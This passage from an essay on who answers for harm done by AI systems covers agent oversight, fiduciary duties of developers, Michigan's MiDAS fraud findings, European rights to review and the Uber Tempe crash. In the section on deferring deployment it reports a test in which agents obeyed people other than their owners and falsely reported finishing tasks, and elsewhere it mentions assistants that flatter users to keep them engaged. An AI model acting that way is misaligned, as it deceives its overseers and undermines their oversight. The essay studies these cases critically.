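The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. A housing agent that met the condition would approve more tenants if the office raised the income limit, but would not change its decision because of the font on a pay slip.

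Under the tracing condition, the system's actions must be traceable to at least one of the people who design or use it. That person must have a proper moral and technical understanding of the system and be in a position to take responsibility.

A self-driving car could meet the tracking condition and fail the tracing condition. Suppose it brakes for pedestrians, gives way to ambulances and slows down near schools, and would drive differently if people's reasons for wanting this changed. But the person supervising it doesn't understand traffic rules, which is an example Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues give of lacking the necessary understanding. Suppose also that the manufacturer bought the driving software from a company that has since closed, and nobody left knows how it performs in fog. The car might drive well for years, but if it hits a cyclist in fog, nobody can explain why that risk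 was acceptable, because nobody understood it.

Deployers cannot always make someone answerable for a system by appointing a supervisor, because she can understand the system only if the developer understands it and passes that knowledge on. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority to control the system, so that operators don't take the blame for failures they could not prevent.

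The tracking condition does not specify whose reasons should count. A housing office under pressure to save money might want an agent that refuses as many people as possible, and the agent might respond perfectly to that wish. The phrase "relevant moral reasons" presumably excludes this wish, but engineers still need to know which reasons to include.

### Overseeing an agent without approving every step

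Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, look for those reasons in the roles of the person who uses the agent. Their example is an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It processes dozens of items an hour: it sorts her messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings, declines unimportant requests and passes on anything that needs her attention.

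If she had to approve every action, the agent would save her little work on her correspondence. But if she only checked general patterns occasionally, she could miss harms that build up slowly. Over one week, the agent might decline several meetings, each for a good reason, such as a clash with an earlier appointment. Students tend to ask for supervision at short notice, so most of the refusals would fall on them. She would never have agreed to neglect her students, but no single refusal would show that this was happening. The agent might also send an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people who each have a plausible reason to see it, and so spread confidential work much further than she would allow.

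Baum and colleagues propose that she do much of her overseeing before and after the agent acts. She first writes a "normative agenda", which sets out the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, and the values that should guide it when the rules don't cover a case. The agenda also specifies when the agent must hand a matter back to her, so she still oversees it live at the points she has chosen. She might forbid the agent to send manuscripts outside the group and require it to consult her before it declines a second request from the same student.

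The agent works alone until one of those points comes up. At the end of the week, she reads the record of what it did and why. She notices how many students it turned away and realises that she had never written down her commitment to them. She adds it to the agenda, then checks the next week's record to see whether the change worked. Baum and colleagues call this process a spiral because each round should improve the agenda.

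She depends on the developer for all of this. The agent must be able to treat her instructions as reasons that allow exceptions, because no fixed list of rules will cover every message. She needs a record that shows patterns across many actions and is short enough for her to read. Her corrections must take effect quickly, without anyone retraining the whole system. Something must also make the agent follow its agenda, such as its training, limits on its tools, or a monitor that stops it when it crosses a boundary.

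Baum and colleagues then argue that overseeing an agent in this way is itself how a person fulfills a moral duty. Roles bring duties to guard against particular harms, as drivers must guard against collisions and surgeons against injuring patients. The group leader's agenda comes from her roles, since she owes supervision to her students and confidentiality to her institution. They argue that when someone hands work to an agent, guarding against harm means setting the agenda, inspecting the results and revising the agenda, so the group leader's only duty of protection in that role is to oversee the agent properly.

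The claim that guarding against harm consists in oversight is the easiest to doubt, because she could also protect her students by keeping their requests away from the agent, or by not using one. Baum and colleagues reply that deciding whether to deploy an agent is part of oversight, and that perfunctory oversight does not count. Their claim then holds, but partly because they stretch "oversight" to cover every precaution she ought to take. A weaker claim is enough to show that developers have an obligation. Anyone who hands work to an agent must guard against the harm it may do, and they cannot do that without a way to set limits, see what happened and make corrections. Baum and colleagues accept that the developer has a separate duty to supply a system that people can oversee.

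Their account covers a single person supervising one or more agents in a setting with recognisable norms. They do not extend it to groups of agents that negotiate with one another, or to cases where the overseer is an institution. It therefore needs more work before it can apply to the agents that hacked Hugging Face, or even to the housing office.

### Answering without being at fault

Suppose the group leader does everything right, and a confidential draft still leaks through an exchange nobody could have foreseen. She is not to blame, but Baum and colleagues maintain that she still owes the draft's author an account of what happened. They call this strict moral answerability, an idea one of them had developed in *Strict Moral Answerability* (Kiener 2024).

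Kiener begins with an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would still be shocking if the driver told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. Strict answerability does not require fault. The word "strict" comes from law, where people can be guilty of some offences without intention, recklessness or negligence.

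The philosopher David Shoemaker's theory implies the opposite. On his view, people are answerable for a harm only if it reflects their judgment, so that they have reason to look back and change how they make decisions. The careful driver has nothing to change. Shoemaker also argues that people can answer for failing to act on a reason only if they had the opportunity to act on it in the situation, and a driver who could not have seen the child had no such opportunity.

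Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity to act on the relevant reasons, but he argues that this opportunity can come before the accident. The driver could have acted on the reasons against killing children when he checked his brakes or decided whether he was too tired to drive. The group leader had similar opportunities each time she revised the agenda. People can therefore be answerable for a type of harm they had a duty to guard against, even if they could not have foreseen the particular case. Kiener (2025) has since applied the idea to AI in a book.

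His reply is persuasive about explanations. The driver may have nothing to change, but he can still tell the parents what precautions he took and why they were not enough. Shoemaker might object that any witness could describe the accident, but the parents have a claim on the driver that they don't have on a passer-by, because he exposed the child to the risk. Kiener's view also sensibly excludes the person in Trusilo and Danks's example whose breathing sets off a hidden machine. That person had no duty to guard against such deaths, and so has no precautions to account for.

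When an AI agent causes harm, several parties may owe an explanation for it. The group leader is open to blame if she wrote a careless agenda, and the developer has to answer if the agent ignored a sensible one. Baum and colleagues insist that one person's greater responsibility does not reduce anyone else's, so the developer and the group leader can each be fully answerable.

A developer can be answerable for an accident before anyone blames it, but explaining what happened is only the first stage. A developer that publishes a long report, expresses regret and carries on as before is still open to blame unless it can show that it acted rightly, or that it made a mistake for which nobody could fairly blame it. Baum and colleagues treat compensation as a further question. They also admit that agendas and inspection records can create an illusion of control if people produce them only to satisfy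 a regulator.

A more serious weakness is that the people with a right to an answer often have no power to get one. Medsker and Virmani complain that the European Union has withdrawn its planned AI Liability Directive and that meaningful enforcement of its AI Act has been delayed until 2027 or 2028. Matthias, who has come to a similar view, told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". A moral duty to answer cannot replace enforcement, but it does affect what developers should build, because an explanation is of little use if nobody outside the company can check it against reliable records.

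### When nobody can oversee a system

Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents need this kind of oversight, and nobody can yet build agents that allow it, people should put off deploying them. Many developers would resist this conclusion, but Baum and colleagues reject the alternative of lowering the standard until existing products meet it.

They also believe current agents fall short. They cite a test on live systems that found eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people other than their owners, and some reported finishing tasks they had not finished. False reports are especially damaging to oversight because the group leader relies on the record to learn what the agent did.

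A simpler precaution can sometimes make delay unnecessary. A secretary agent with no access to manuscripts cannot leak them, however poor its records are. The duty to wait may also be outweighed if waiting would lead to deaths. The housing office would find it harder to justify not waiting, since its officials can keep deciding applications while the developer improves the agent.

### Giving operators grounds to disagree

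Organisations often make an official responsible for a system's decisions, but she can properly answer for them only if she had a real chance to disagree. Some ethicists therefore argue that designers have a duty of operator contestability, meaning that a system's supervisors must be able to challenge its output. To do this, supervisors need the relevant information and the authority and mental capacity to act on it. The duty falls on designers because an official cannot weigh evidence that the system does not display.

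Two kinds of warning would help. An undercutting defeater is information that the system is unreliable in this particular case. It weakens the grounds for believing the output, which may still be correct. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is wrong.

In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people because the crew thought it was a military aircraft. An operator had forgotten to reset the range of the identification system, which had picked up a plane on the ground at an Iranian base. An alert about the setting would have given the crew reason to doubt the identification. The schedule of civilian flights and the readings that showed the aircraft climbing, rather than descending to attack, could have shown that it was wrong. The crew had both on board, but they misread the schedule in the confusion, and the readings were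 on a screen far from the one they were watching. Designers must therefore ensure that a warning reaches the operator in time.

In 2013, the Dutch tax authority introduced an algorithm that labelled some benefit applications as potentially fraudulent. An official then decided whether to treat the applicant as a suspect, but managers deliberately let her see only whether the algorithm had marked the application as suspicious at that stage. Her role was close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example of someone who presses a button when a light comes on. The algorithm wrongly marked many people with dual nationality. In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority ruled that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and the affair contributed to the government's resignation in 2021.

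Designers could have given her both kinds of warning. The system might have given her reasons to distrust the label by showing which facts had most affected the result, or by alerting her when an application was very different from those in the training data. It could also have warned her that fraudsters had changed their methods since the training. Tax records might have provided evidence against the label itself, if they showed that the applicant had lived at the stated address and paid taxes for years. The designers could also have rerun each suspicious application with only the nationality changed, and told the official if the label disappeared.

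Warnings take time to read, and an official who receives too many may make worse decisions, so designers have to choose how strong a doubt must be before the system shows it. She also can't learn the right decision from a warning that the system is unreliable. Designers can only include the evidence they think to look for, and the applicant may have some of the best evidence, such as a letter from the childcare provider confirming that the child attended. In the first stage of the Dutch checks, a parent with such a letter had no way to show it to the official.

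## What is owed to users and to people judged by a system

Officials treated the parent with the childcare provider's letter as a suspect without hearing her side, and she could object to that even if their algorithm seldom made mistakes. Her claim is against the people who had power over her. Users of AI systems may have similar claims against developers, and so may people who never chose to deal with a system.

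### Developers as fiduciaries

A trustee who manages a child's inheritance has power over interests the child cannot protect. The law calls this trustee a fiduciary and requires her to use that power for the child's benefit. In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026), the philosopher Benjamin Lange argues that the developer of an AI assistant can stand in the same relationship to its users.

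The developer of an AI assistant decides how it behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes if a user seems unwell. Those choices affect the user's mental health, judgment and time. She cannot inspect the training data or the tests, so she cannot check whether the assistant serves her interests. Over months of use, she tells it more about herself and arranges her work around it, so she comes to depend on the developer's decisions.

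Power and dependence alone do not make someone a fiduciary, since employers have power over their employees without being their fiduciaries. Lange adds that a fiduciary must have undertaken to act in the other person's interest, and that the other person must reasonably rely on that undertaking. A developer can undertake this implicitly by designing an assistant to express concern for the user and invite her confidence. Lange notes that fiduciary law typically treats such undertakings as binding even if the contract disclaims them.

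Four duties follow, including loyalty, which forbids the developer from putting its own interests above the user's. A trustee who invests a child's money in a business from which she profits breaks this duty even if the investment does well, because nobody can rely on her judgment while she stands to gain. A developer that trains an assistant to keep people talking has a similar conflict of interest. Lange would require the developer to remove the conflict or, failing that, to prevent it from influencing its decisions, for example by separating the staff who pursue engagement from those who train the assistant. If neither works, the developer must stop the activity that creates the conflict.

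Care requires competent and informed judgment. Candour requires the developer to tell users what they need to know to protect themselves, including important changes before they happen. Lange cites research on a companion app whose developer changed how the app behaved without telling anyone. The share of posts about mental health in a community of the app's users then rose roughly fivefold.

Good faith limits the purposes for which a developer may change an assistant. Suppose a developer makes its assistant argue back more often because the developer believes this is good for people. Suppose too that it announces the change in advance and expects to lose business. Lange holds that this still wrongs users who had set up the assistant to work differently, because they never authorised the developer to decide how they should live.

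This is in tension with his account of flattery. Lange thinks a developer breaks the duties of loyalty and candour if it lets an assistant flatter users to keep them engaged, but the obvious correction is an assistant that argues back more. He can reconcile the two only if the developer can tell a harmful pattern from a preference it merely dislikes. He accepts that the developer should not make this judgment alone, and suggests giving it to independent reviewers.

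### The obligation to know

Some harms build up too slowly for a user to notice. A person prone to delusions may lose touch with reality over several weeks while an assistant keeps agreeing with her, even though each reply looks harmless on its own. The developer can compare the records of millions of people and detect an increase in harm too small to show up in a study of a thousand.

Lange concludes that a developer breaks its duty of care if it could detect such a pattern but doesn't look, even if it could not have prevented the harm. In Lange's view, developers must monitor their users as a group for gradual changes as well as emergencies, and decide in advance who will act on a warning and how.

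Lange accepts that a fiduciary need only make reasonable inquiries, but he doesn't let the developer decide what is reasonable. If a developer claims that such monitoring is impossible or too expensive, reviewers with no commercial tie to it should see its training data, monitoring systems and cost estimates, and have the authority to publish what they find. A developer that makes this claim without submitting it to such a review has not met its duty. The same rule would help settle whether any other safeguard is proportionate, because a developer usually knows the cost better than anyone else and has a reason to exaggerate it.

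A developer might also choose a design that keeps it from learning of harms. Lange allows encryption that protects users' privacy but not encryption that serves to hide harms from the developer, and he would tell the two apart by the developer's documented reasons. That test may be hard to apply, since a company can have both motives and record only the concern for privacy.

Lange admits that the obligation to know also gives companies power over users. To notice that people are becoming delusional, a company has to analyse some of their most private conversations, and the same analysis could reveal who is lonely enough to pay for a more affectionate companion. The duty of loyalty forbids that use, but users cannot see whether the company complies, and Lange does not resolve the conflict with privacy. Outside reviewers should therefore check both whether the company looks for such problems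 and what it does with its findings. The company could also study patterns across many users without reading named people's conversations, but it would then be less able to help a particular person in danger.

### Whether this is just a sale

Someone who sells a hammer must make sure the head stays on, but he need not watch what the buyer does with the hammer or put her interests before his own. A developer might say it sells software on the same terms. Lange answers that an ordinary sale is a single exchange for a finished product, whereas the company behind an assistant continues to support the user and can change the assistant at any time.

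On its own, that reply would also apply to a music streaming service, which continues for years, changes at the company's discretion and keeps records of its customers. Few people would call the company their trustee. Lange's argument therefore depends on the undertaking, and it is hard to say when a friendly manner amounts to one. A shopkeeper who remembers her customers' children has not promised to manage their affairs. The argument is strong for an app sold as a devoted companion but weak for a tool used once to correct a spreadsheet. Lange thinks it applies to a general assistant if a person uses the assistant for months and entrusts it with personal information.

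Critics of earlier proposals to treat all digital platforms as fiduciaries doubted that companies could be loyal to the people whose attention they sell. They also feared that the fiduciary label would displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting his claim to extended use of assistants and presenting it as a complement to regulation. He also warns that developers might adopt his measures for show and leave the conflict of interest in place.

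A developer that rejects the fiduciary label still has to monitor for serious harm under the duty of precaution. Under the fiduciary argument, users may also object to a conflict of interest before it hurts anyone. But Lange's argument covers only people who use an assistant voluntarily, so it does not cover the tenant, who did not choose the housing office's agent.

### People who never chose the system

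The tenant has not confided in the agent or relied on its developer, and she cannot go elsewhere because only one office in her city pays rent support. She may still claim an explanation of the refusal, a hearing before a person who can change it, and repayment of what she lost. Together these make the decision contestable, meaning that people can effectively challenge it and have it changed. Operator contestability gives this power only to the official who supervises the agent.

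One argument for these claims is that they help correct mistakes. The tenant can prove that her bonus came only once, but she won't think to do so unless somebody tells her the agent counted it as monthly pay. In American constitutional law, due process protects this opportunity to correct mistakes. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state cuts off someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it told courts to weigh the person's interest, the risk of error and the probable value of further safeguards against the burden on the government. Like the Hand formula, this test gives little support to a hearing that would rarely change the result.

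Another argument for review applies even to a system that makes no mistakes. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defends an old idea of freedom as the absence of domination. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes, but only as long as the master allows it. Pettit concludes that the slave is unfree because he has no control over the master's power to interfere in his life. An office that can refuse people without explanation or appeal has a similar power over them, even if every refusal is correct.

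A human reviewer does not automatically remove that power, since an official who decides on a whim is a classic example of domination. A published rule that a computer applies to everyone may leave less room for favouritism. Pettit's argument therefore supports a reviewer who has to give reasons and whose decisions a court can overrule. The reviewer must also be free to consider facts that the system's designers did not foresee, because applying the same rules again would usually repeat the mistake.

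### Michigan's MiDAS system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which made decisions on a large scale without such protections. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan observed that the software was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules, which the court called logic trees.

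MiDAS compared what employers reported with what people had claimed. If it found a discrepancy, it sent a questionnaire. Anyone who did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, automatically received a finding of intentional fraud, and the new form did not warn people of this. The software could not determine what a person had intended, but people who replied could also receive a fraud finding for choosing certain multiple-choice answers, even if they stated that any mistake was unintentional.

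MiDAS usually made these findings at night, then sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents. The notices explained why the agency thought it had overpaid, but not why it thought the person had lied. Penalties were up to four times the overpayment, and people had 30 days to appeal. After that, MiDAS demanded payment and, if necessary, intercepted tax refunds. The agency could then take money from wages.

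Patti Jo Cahoo, who had received benefits in 2013, learned that she owed $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. The agency had posted its questionnaire to an online account she no longer checked because she was no longer claiming benefits. Kristen Mendyk's questionnaires and notices went to an address she had left. The state collected nearly $6,000 from her tax refunds and wages. She later admitted reporting the wrong wages but said it was a mistake.

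Many accusations arose because the agency wrongly averaged earnings over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. If the agency spreads her earnings evenly, she appears to have earned $500 every week, including the eight in which she claimed to have no work. This kind of averaging accounted for 72 per cent of the reversals in one group of cases that staff had helped to decide, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

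The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after staff reported that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, a US Labor Department official warned the agency that automated systems are not allowed to make such findings. State auditors concluded in 2016 that the agency needed to tell people more clearly why it accused them, as FOX 17 reported in *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016).

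The agency eventually re-examined all the cases from those 22 months, which concerned 49,910 people. An early, partial review had found 93 per cent of the fraud findings wrong, as Michigan Public reported in *State review* (2016). The final results appear in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The unemployment agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and nobody had appealed, and 44 per cent of the 22,589 that the computer had begun and then referred to an investigator. In total, it withdrew about 44,000 fraud findings, or 70 per cent of those it re-examined.

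In most of the reversed cases, the agency still believed that it had overpaid the accused but no longer thought they had meant to cheat, so these figures do not mean that 70 per cent of the accused had been entitled to all their money. The distinction mattered a great deal to someone like Cahoo, whose penalty was four times the alleged overpayment. The two error rates also do not measure how much the investigators helped, since the cases they received may have differed from the rest. Staff could make fraud findings by following the same logic trees as the computer, which may explain why so many cases with human involvement were still wrong.

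### How the lawsuits ended

In a 2017 federal settlement, Michigan agreed to suspend collection under the automated system and review the system's findings. The agency said that August that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. Grant Bauserman and others had sued the agency in 2015. Seven years later, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled four to three that people could claim damages for a breach of due process if state law gave them no other remedy, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

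The state settled for $20 million, and a court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). About 40,000 people had been falsely accused, but the settlement covered only those who had lost money without a chance to be heard, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). More than 3,000 people qualified. Their lawyer told Bridge Michigan that each would receive more than they had lost.

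Cahoo and four others also sued state officials and the companies behind MiDAS. FAST Enterprises had configured the software, and CSG Government Solutions, a consultancy, had advised the state and managed the project. FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. In 2021, Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected that defence. State law at the time required the agency's representatives to examine claims, and FAST had agreed to make its letters comply with legal requirements.

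CSG had recommended that an examiner review each decision the system proposed. But it had also helped write a specification for software that would decide cases "without staff intervention", and had encouraged the agency to overcome its staff's reluctance to find fraud. The judge held that the evidence against both companies was enough to let the case continue, though he thought FAST had the stronger argument because it may have had little influence over the agency's policies.

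The judge also refused to let the case proceed on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, and dismissed one plaintiff's claims. In June 2023 a federal appeals court granted immunity to the last two officials (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). It reasoned that the four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money from them, and that no clearly established law made this process inadequate. It therefore did not decide whether the process was adequate. The four then settled with FAST and CSG for $180,000, and both companies denied responsibility, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. Because of the settlement, no jury decided what the builders of such a system owe the people it accuses.

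### Rights to explanation and review in Europe

European law gives people more specific protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law authorises it. In cases of contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must include suitable safeguards, which Article 22 does not list. A benefits office would usually rely on such a law, so the tenant's protection would depend heavily on how her legislature had written it.

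The word "solely" is another weakness, because an office might avoid the article by having an official approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

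Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions made partly by humans. It applies when a deployer relies on the output of certain high-risk systems, such as those used to grant, reduce or reclaim essential public benefits, and the decision significantly affects someone in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not entitle her to a new decision or a human reviewer, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. The deployer must provide the explanation, but it can explain only what the developer has made it possible to know.

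### Who is able to appeal

Rights like these help only people who discover the decision, understand it and have time to challenge it. Those who most need rent support may be ill, read the language poorly or have just moved. A developer or deployer could then claim that its decisions were fair because people can appeal them, even though hardly anyone does.

The Michigan figures strongly support this objection. Appeals resolved only 4,955 fraud cases, about 7 per cent of the total, and the other 62,784 were not appealed. The agency later reversed most of the unchallenged findings. Silence was therefore poor evidence of guilt, although MiDAS treated it as conclusive. Appeals were also slow, and FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016) reported a backlog of more than 26,000.

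Still, an appeal can give a person her only way to clear her name, and it can alert an agency to mistakes its staff have missed. The objection shows that a right of appeal should not be the only protection. Designers could have the system send unanswered questionnaires to an official instead of recording a confession, and hold back penalties until someone has confirmed that the accused person received the notice. Officials could also re-examine a random sample of unchallenged decisions. If one tenant proves that the housing agent misread her bonus, the office should look for the same mistake in every other file, including those of tenants who never complained.

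## How the duty is shared among developers, deployers, users and governments

To find the mistake from the tenant's case in other people's files, the housing office needs a record of which figure the agent took from each pay slip and how it classified that figure, but the developer decided what the agent records. The argument's third premise, that only the developer can build some mechanisms of oversight and review, generalises from cases like this one.

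### The developer as toolmaker

A developer might argue that it only makes a tool and does not choose how the tool is used. A general-purpose model can draft a wedding speech, summarise a contract or assess a rent application. A housing office that chooses to use the model for rent applications knows the tenants, the benefit rules and the damage that a wrongful refusal does, so it can design better checks than the developer could. On this view, the developer is like a steelmaker, which owes its customers steel of the stated strength, while the engineers who design a bridge are responsible for whether it stands.

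The objection is also political. Anyone who designs a safeguard has to decide how much delay to accept for how much safety, and whose losses matter most. Citizens can vote out a government that decides badly, but not a company's board. If a few companies build their own idea of proper supervision into software that every public office uses, they make decisions that belong to legislatures. The Pentagon also made this complaint in its dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. The political scientist Maria Hedlund shares part of this worry, warning in *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation* (2022) that giving designers responsibility for the values in AI systems may increase their influence at the public's expense.

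This argument is strong against a developer that dictates what a public office may do, but much weaker against one that supplies the means of supervision. With a log, a pause control and a setting that sends doubtful cases to an official, the office, or the legislature above it, can decide how strict the office should be and then check whether the agent complies. A developer that leaves out these tools gives the public less control.

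The comparison with steel fails because a bridge engineer can learn nearly everything she needs to know about a beam by testing it. The housing office can test the agent too, and without the developer's help it can restrict the files the agent opens, hold refusals in a queue and record every document the agent requests. But if the model runs on the developer's computers, the office cannot examine its workings or retrain it. The office also cannot see the results of the developer's own tests unless the developer shares them.

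The third premise is therefore true of some mechanisms and false of others, such as the appeals desk, which a developer can leave to the office. But the word "only" makes the premise stronger than the argument needs. Htin's point about cost makes the log the developer's responsibility even if each office could build a reliable one for itself at great expense.

### The problem of many hands

Each party has an interest in passing the work to someone else. The National University of Singapore (NUS, 2026) reported after a roundtable on responsibility for AI that developers may seek to limit their liability for how people use their models. Deployers want as little responsibility as possible for what they cannot control.

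In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the resulting difficulty the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson thought it was a mistake to blame whoever is at the top, since that person may have known nothing about the matter, or to blame only the organisation, since every member then escapes blame. He preferred to ask what each official did, knew and could have refused to do.

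In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing. One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its software contained errors, and its manufacturer had removed the hardware locks that had protected patients from a similar error in an earlier model. Testing was poor, and operators had grown used to dismissing obscure error messages. Everyone involved could therefore point to somebody else whose care would have prevented the injuries.

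Unlike in Matthias's responsibility gap, several people here may be at fault, but each one's fault looks too small to explain the harm.

Hedlund thinks a company can be responsible as a single body because it has aims and recognised ways of making decisions. Many AI products come from loose networks of contractors, which have neither. For example, one company might train a model, another adapt it for housing offices, and a third supply the income records, while the housing office sets the rules for payment. Each may do its part competently while nobody checks how the parts work together.

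### Contribution, benefit and position

Somebody has to allocate the work before any harm occurs. *Distribution of responsibility for AI development* (Hedlund and Persson, 2025) describes this prospective responsibility as an obligation to "see to it" that something happens. In her earlier article, Hedlund makes capacity a basic requirement, since it makes no sense to oblige people to do what they cannot. Many parties may have the capacity, so she considers three further principles, largely from debates about climate change.

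Under the contribution principle, those who caused a problem must put it right, as when polluters pay. Under the benefit principle, those who gain from an activity are responsible for its bad effects. Under the position principle, responsibility falls on whoever has the power, knowledge and resources to act, whatever they did in the past. In the housing agent case, the principles give different answers about the responsibilities of a company, an engineer and a user.

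| Principle | The company that developed the agent | An engineer who worked on its log | An official who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Corrects faults that came from training, design or release | Corrects gaps that she left in the log | Corrects harm from careless instructions or misuse |
| Benefit | Pays a large share, because it earns the revenue | Pays little, since she gains only a salary | Pays little, since most of the savings go to the office |
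| Position | Builds what customers cannot add, and tells them its limits | Reports faults to people who can delay the release | Uses the controls and reports errors |

None of the principles is enough by itself. Contribution works well after an accident, but a new system has not yet hurt anyone. The principle can be adapted to assign the duty to whoever is creating the risk, mainly the developer and the deployer. Benefit is hard to measure in advance, and it is a better guide to who should pay for a safeguard than to who should build one, because an investor may profit from the agent without knowing how it works.

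Assigning the duty by position gives the clearest answer, but Hedlund sees two difficulties. It can burden people who did nothing to cause the problem, and they may see that as illegitimate. It also gives more responsibility, and with it more influence, to companies that are already powerful. She also considers how much each party would have to sacrifice, so the most capable party need not do the work if another capable party can do it at less sacrifice.

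Capacity also changes, partly through people's own choices. A company that dismisses its safety staff cannot then use having nobody to run the tests as an excuse. An engineer who reported a fault and was overruled has a much better excuse, because her employer controls her time and the release date. The tenant can do hardly anything to prevent errors, so she should carry little of the burden. But she is the most exposed to them, so she has a strong claim to a say in how the office uses the agent.

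### Why shares of responsibility need not add up to one

The housing office can accept responsibility without reducing the developer's. Financial compensation, however, is a fixed sum. If a court awards the tenant $10,000 and the office pays $6,000, the developer has only $4,000 left to pay.

Duties of care, by contrast, don't divide neatly among the people who hold them. Suppose two lifeguards are watching the same pool, both start reading, and a swimmer drowns. Neither can claim to be only half responsible, because each had a duty to watch the whole pool and either alone could have saved the swimmer. Strict answerability doesn't divide neatly either, because the office can explain why it trusted the agent, but only the developer can explain why it released the agent with that fault. Many legal systems let a victim collect all her damages from any one of several wrongdoers and leave the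 wrongdoers to settle the shares among themselves.

When two lifeguards share a pool, the danger is that each relies on the other. A sensible manager gives each of them one end to watch, but expects either to dive in if she notices trouble at the other end. Hedlund's account of responsibility allows for this arrangement, because someone can see to it that a thing happens without doing it herself. The developer has to make sure that an official in the housing office can read the refusals, though it doesn't have to read them itself. It also has to act if it learns that its customers routinely switch off the approval step.

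### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had added its own automated driving system to the car, a Volvo. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

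The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 44 mph. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | What the system took her for | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
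| 5.6 | A vehicle | Judged that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | An unknown object | Assumed that she was stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle and an unknown object by turns | Predicted that she would stay still or travel along the next lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle | Made the same two predictions |
| 1.5 | An unknown object | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | A bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second |
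| 0.2 | A bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for such pedestrians, and operators told investigators they encountered them routinely.

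Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the system paused while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert the operator when the pause began. After the second had passed, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe.

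The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it may overstate the system's performance, but in a separate test on a closed track with a moving dummy, the standard car also avoided the collision or slowed substantially.

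Vasquez had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and note unusual events on a tablet. Until the previous autumn, two employees had shared this work. Uber then gave all of it to one employee, which allowed the company to put more cars on the road.

The backup driver looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, and streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. She looked up about one second before the crash and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports, however, that her lawyers said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she read a work messaging app on another phone.
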